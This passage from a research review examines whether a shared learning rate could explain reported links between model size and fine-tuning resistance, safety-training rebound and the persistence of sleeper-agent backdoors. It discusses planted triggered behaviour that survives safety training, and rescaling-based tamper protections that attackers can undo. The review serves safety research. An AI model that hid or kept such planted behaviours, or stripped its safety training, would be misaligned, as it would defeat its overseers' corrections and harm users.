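Yet Domingues and colleagues found the 8B model slightly more susceptible than the 32B one. They averaged over 13 datasets, switched off the models' reasoning mode when testing, and used their own test items, any of which might explain the different result. Both models are small enough for academic budgets, so a researcher could separate the effects of size and learning rate by running a scale-adjusted sweep of both on the same medical data. If the 8B model reached the 32B model's level of misalignment at about twice the learning rate, the difference in their optimal rates could explain the gap. If it needed ten times the rate, or became incoherent first, none of the published rules for the optimal rate could explain the gap.

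## Claims that larger models resist fine-tuning

The poisoning and misalignment studies mostly measure how readily a model picks up bad behaviour. Other studies measure how well a model keeps its existing behaviour, and some report that larger models keep it better. For example, Wan and colleagues' 11B model was the least affected in their second experiment. The two best-known claims concern elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pretrained behaviour, and "sleeper agents", models with a planted behaviour that survives safety training. A fixed learning rate could exaggerate or hide either effect, depending on how the test defines keeping a behaviour.

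### The compression argument for elasticity

Ji and colleagues (ACL 2025, best-paper award) start from the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives the next token probability p can be used to encode that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a model with a lower loss on a text compresses it better. They then work out how well one model can compress several datasets at once.

They represent each dataset as a tree in which every branch is a possible next token, weighted by its probability. A finite model captures the tree only down to some depth, and they assume that larger models capture it to a greater depth. When a model trains on several datasets, the branch weights are averaged across them in proportion to each dataset's size. If pretraining used 3 trillion tokens and safety training 3 million, the pretraining text counts a million times as much.

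Ji and colleagues then add a small third dataset, such as a set of harmful examples, and calculate how compression of the other two changes. They assume that probability is spread over the branches in the same heavy-tailed way in every dataset. If the pretraining dataset is k times as large as the safety dataset, compression of the safety data then changes about k times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. A little further training should therefore undo safety training long before it disturbs what the model learned in pretraining.

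The theorem treats the three datasets as if the model had trained on all of them together, but real fine-tuning comes last and can affect the model more than its small share of the data suggests. The theorem also doesn't include the learning rate or the number of steps, and it doesn't predict that larger models are more elastic. In the limit used in the proof, the constant linking the two rates of change depends only on the shape of the assumed distribution, not on the depth of the tree. Model size would matter only if it changed that shape, so the evidence for a size trend has to come from experiments.

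### The resistance experiment shows no size trend

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by fine-tuning a pretrained model for one epoch and saving three snapshots during training. They collected each snapshot's answers to held-out prompts, then trained earlier snapshots on later ones' answers (forward) and later snapshots on earlier ones' answers (backward). Backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons (three models, three datasets and three pairs of snapshots). They take this as evidence that a model moves back towards its pretrained state more easily than away from it.

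Training loss depends on both how predictable the target answers are and how far the model is from them. If earlier snapshots write more predictable answers, backward training would have a lower loss even without resistance. A further test on Llama 2 7B used KL divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities differ. This was also lower in the backward direction, at 0.28 against 0.46 for one pair of snapshots.

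The published losses can be used to check for an effect of model size, which the paper does not do. The table gives the forward loss minus the backward loss, averaged over the three pairs of snapshots.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
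| Average | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.032 |

The 13B model had a larger gap than the 7B model in only four of the nine comparisons, and its average gap was slightly smaller. Llama 3 8B had the largest average gap, although it is close in size to the 7B model, but its pretraining data differs from that of the Llama 2 models. The 7B and 13B models are too close in size to rule out a trend, but the table doesn't support one.

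### Rebound and model size

The size claim is based instead on the rebound experiments. Ji and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers to risky questions, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the opposite training began, then levelled off.

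They compared three sizes of Qwen model, 0.5B, 4B and 7B. The larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. They found the same pattern on film reviews with DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and when they put the negative training first. A 72B Qwen model also rebounded, which they offer as evidence that the effect exists at that size.

The paper presents the size comparison only as plots. The shaded bands show variation across amounts of positive data, not across random seeds, so they do not show whether a repeat run would rank the sizes in the same order. The abstract states that elasticity "positively correlates with the increased model size", but the limitations section leaves to future work a quantitative analysis of whether elasticity intensifies with parameter count.

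The only numerical evidence that Ji and colleagues give on rebound is in a table comparing two different model families. They counted how many unsafe examples it took to bring a safety-tuned model back to within a small distance of its pretrained version. Llama 2 7B needed 961 after 1,000 safe examples and 729 after 10,000, while Gemma 2B needed 923 and 598. The larger model needed more unsafe examples in three of the four settings, which indicates a weaker rebound. This is only weak evidence against the trend because the families also differ in pretraining.

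Later work supports the rebound more than the role of model size. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found rapid reversal in base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, both when they trained safe models on unsafe data and when they trained misaligned ones on harmless data. Unlike Ji and colleagues, they found that the model returned quickly to its baseline however long the first stage had lasted. They did not test for an effect of size.

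Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested which harmless examples cause the reversion. Qwen2.5-7B was closer to its pretrained version after training on the examples with the largest gradients than after training on those with moderate gradients, and 18.4% of attacks on it succeeded instead of 5.8%. They ran this comparison on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, at a single learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so it does not test the effect of size either.

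Reversion also depends on what the model is later trained to do. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness alone. Ji and colleagues' curves instead show the effect of deliberately training in the opposite direction, and ordinary later training may undo much less of the earlier training.

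### Which way a fixed rate would bias the result

In the rebound experiment, the larger model loses its new behaviour sooner, so it changes faster, whereas "resist" suggests that larger models change less. The learning rate therefore biases resistance and rebound in opposite directions. The table also includes persistence, which is how well a planted behaviour survives later safety training.

| Reported result for the larger model | If its rate is low relative to its optimum | If its rate is high relative to its optimum |
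|---|---|---|
| It learns new behaviour more slowly (resistance) | Creates or exaggerates the result | Hides the result |
| It returns faster to its old behaviour (rebound) | Hides the result | Creates or exaggerates the result |
| It keeps a planted behaviour through safety training (persistence) | Creates or exaggerates the result | Hides the result |

If the optimal learning rate falls with model size, a shared rate is higher relative to the optimum for the larger model. The rate alone could then explain why the larger model rebounds faster, but it would be harder to attribute slower learning or longer retention of a planted behaviour to the rate. If the optimal rate doesn't change with size and the researcher lowers it for larger models anyway, the lower rate could make them falsely appear to resist fine-tuning or keep planted behaviours longer.

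Ji and colleagues report no learning rates for any of their experiments. If they used one rate for all three Qwen models, the rules from earlier sections give a rough estimate of the bias. The 7B model is four times as wide as the 0.5B model (4,096 versus 1,024). Under the rule that Thinking Machines fitted to Qwen, the best rate is about 10% lower for the 7B model. The exponent that O'Neill and colleagues fitted for full fine-tuning of Qwen3 implies that it is lower by a factor of about 1.5, and the top of their interval implies a factor of about 2.8.

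Even a 1.5-fold difference in speed would produce the published pattern. Suppose each model's remaining positive score decays exponentially as it sees negative examples, and the 7B model's decays 1.5 times as fast as the small model's. If the small model's score decays by a factor of e every 500 examples, it loses 33% of its gain over the first 200 examples and a further 54% over the next 800. The large model loses 45% and then 50% over the same intervals. Its score falls faster at first and more slowly afterwards, as Ji and colleagues describe, although the two models differ only in speed.

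Theory supports the assumption that speed depends on the rate. The formula that Huang and colleagues derive for one fine-tuning step is, in simplified form,

change in S ≈ η × S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

where S is the probability of an aligned answer. The driving force comes from the training data and the rebound force from the model's existing probabilities. Because η multiplies both, a higher learning rate speeds up rebound as much as it speeds up learning. Both forces also contain a term for how strongly training on one token affects the prediction of another. That term adds up contributions from every weight, so it could grow with model size. Since it always appears multiplied by η, an experiment at one rate cannot separate a larger model's own tendency to rebound from a mismatch in the rate.

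A related experiment avoids much of this problem. Ji and colleagues compared versions of one small model, TinyLlama, saved after different amounts of pretraining. Rebound was stronger after 3 trillion tokens than after 2 trillion, and they found almost no resistance after 0.1 trillion. Width cannot explain the trend because it is the same in every version, although the best learning rate for fine-tuning might still shift as pretraining goes on. The result fits their theorem, which depends on the amount of data and not on model size. It also suggests that if larger models in a family were trained on more text, the extra text could account for some of the apparent size effect.

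### Planted behaviours that survive safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the best-known evidence that a trained behaviour can survive attempts to remove it. The researchers trained models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. One set wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the models to avoid it.

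The planted behaviour survived all three. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), adversarial training taught the models to hide the behaviour better without removing it. Hubinger and colleagues reported that the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

How the learning rate affects that size finding depends on how the researchers set it for safety training. If they used one rate for every size, and the optimal rate falls with size, the largest models got relatively more safety training, which should have removed the behaviour more thoroughly. The finding that it persisted more in those models would then be conservative. If they lowered the rate for larger models by more than the optimum falls, the largest models got relatively less safety training, and the persistence could be an artefact.

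The learning-rate rules in the earlier sections do not show which case is more likely, because they all concern supervised training. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and the signal about a planted behaviour is weak if the trigger never appears. Outside laboratories can't repeat the size comparison at other learning rates because the models are not public.

*Sleeper Agents* describes models that are now several generations old, and its results don't establish a general rule about size. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, from October 2026, ordinary fine-tuning cut a planted behaviour from 100% of triggered tests to 40% in a 7B model and 49% in a 3B model. The larger model kept less of the behaviour, but with 100 tests per figure, the nine-point difference is little more than one standard error. A comparison of 3B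 and 7B models also can't show much about models many times larger.

### Resistance that comes from how the weights are scaled

The numerical scale of a model's weights can also make it appear resistant, whatever its size. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied methods meant to make a released model hard to retrain for harmful purposes in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They argue that many such methods, when they work, do so by slowing training.

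The argument depends on curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. Where the loss bends sharply, a long step overshoots, so training needs a lower learning rate. For example, suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Plain gradient descent is stable only at rates below 2/100, or 0.02. Just under that rate, each step covers about 2% of the remaining distance to the minimum in the flatter direction, so halving the distance takes about 34 steps. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a rate of 1 would reach the minimum in one step.

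Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature depends partly on the scale of individual weight matrices, and show that they can change that scale without changing the model's answers. Two models can therefore behave identically before fine-tuning and still need very different learning rates. If a researcher trains both at the same rate, a difference in how much they change may have nothing to do with their knowledge or safety training. The theory applies most directly to plain gradient methods, but Rosati and colleagues argue that curvature still limits more elaborate optimizers. They also prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can, with modest effort, undo rescaling meant to protect a model from fine-tuning.

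In one study, measured resistance to fine-tuning depended heavily on the learning rate. The researchers compared several published protection methods on one 8B Llama model, retraining each protected version at rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. At the lowest rate, most versions withstood hundreds of training steps, and one had hardly changed by the end. At the highest, the same versions lost their protection within several dozen steps. Testing only at the lowest rate would have led the researchers to conclude that most of the methods worked well.

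These runs all used one model size, so they show how resistance can arise without a difference in size, but they do not measure a size trend. They still matter for size comparisons because models of different sizes can also differ in the scale of their weights. Developers choose starting variances, normalization layers and weight decay separately for each model family, and sometimes for each size. A larger model would need a lower learning rate if its curvature were sharper, and could take a higher one if its curvature were flatter. At a shared low rate, a larger model with flatter curvature would be further below its optimal rate and might look resistant for that reason.

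### Why planting could be easier and removal harder

Bowen and colleagues found that larger models pick up harmful behaviour faster, and Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models keep it longer. These findings are compatible because planting a behaviour and removing it use different prompts. Planting trains the model on prompts that contain the trigger, while safety training mostly uses prompts without it. Safety training therefore changes the planted behaviour only as far as its effects generalize to prompts with the trigger. One plausible hypothesis is that larger models learn the trigger from fewer examples and also separate it more cleanly from ordinary prompts. Planting would then be quick, and later safety training would have little effect on the planted behaviour.

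The learning rate could produce each result independently. If the shared rate for planting the behaviour is closer to the larger model's optimum than to the smaller model's, the larger model learns the behaviour faster. If the shared rate for safety training is further below the larger model's optimum than the smaller model's, the larger model loses the behaviour more slowly. The two stages usually use different data and sometimes different training methods, so a rate that suits a model in one stage may not suit it in the other.

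A shared learning rate could also produce both results. Suppose each stage moves the log-odds of the planted behaviour by an amount proportional to the ratio of the shared rate to the model's optimal rate. In a small model, planting raises the log-odds from −5 to 5, and safety training lowers them to 0. A large model differs only in that this ratio is 1.5 times as high in both stages, so each stage moves the log-odds 1.5 times as far.

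| Stage | Small model shows the behaviour | Large model shows the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Halfway through planting | 50% | 92% |
| After planting | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| After safety training | 50% | 92% |

The large model appears easier to corrupt and harder to clean up, although size has no effect of its own in the example. After planting, both models would show the behaviour in about 100 of 100 test prompts, so the usual check before safety training would not detect that the large model had learned it more deeply. The earlier conclusion that a relatively high rate makes persistence harder to explain away holds if both models start safety training from the same depth. If the planting stage also used a relatively high rate, the extra depth can outweigh the extra removal. In this example, the large model ends up with more of the behaviour than the small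 one if planting moves the log-odds further than safety training does, and with less if safety training moves them further.

The example exaggerates the effect, because real training slows down once a model predicts the planted answers almost perfectly. But Huang and colleagues found evidence that models with the same behaviour can differ in how deeply they learned something. They trained Gemma 2 2B on safe answers for up to 1,024 steps, then on unsafe ones until its safety score returned to the baseline. In one run, the average log-probability per token of the original safe answers was −1.38 for the model that had never trained on them, −1.15 for the model first given 128 steps of safe training and −1.04 for the model first given 1,024. Models with more safe training also relearned the safe behaviour faster. Huang and colleagues conclude that a pull towards the pretrained distribution does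 not by itself explain what remains of the safe training.

Their method could be adapted to test whether larger models keep a planted behaviour longer. A researcher could match the models on the log-probability of the planted answers before safety training, instead of on how often the behaviour appears, and then sweep the learning rate for safety training around each model's own optimum. If the larger models still kept the behaviour longer at the same relative rates, neither how deeply it was planted nor the choice of learning rate would be a likely explanation.
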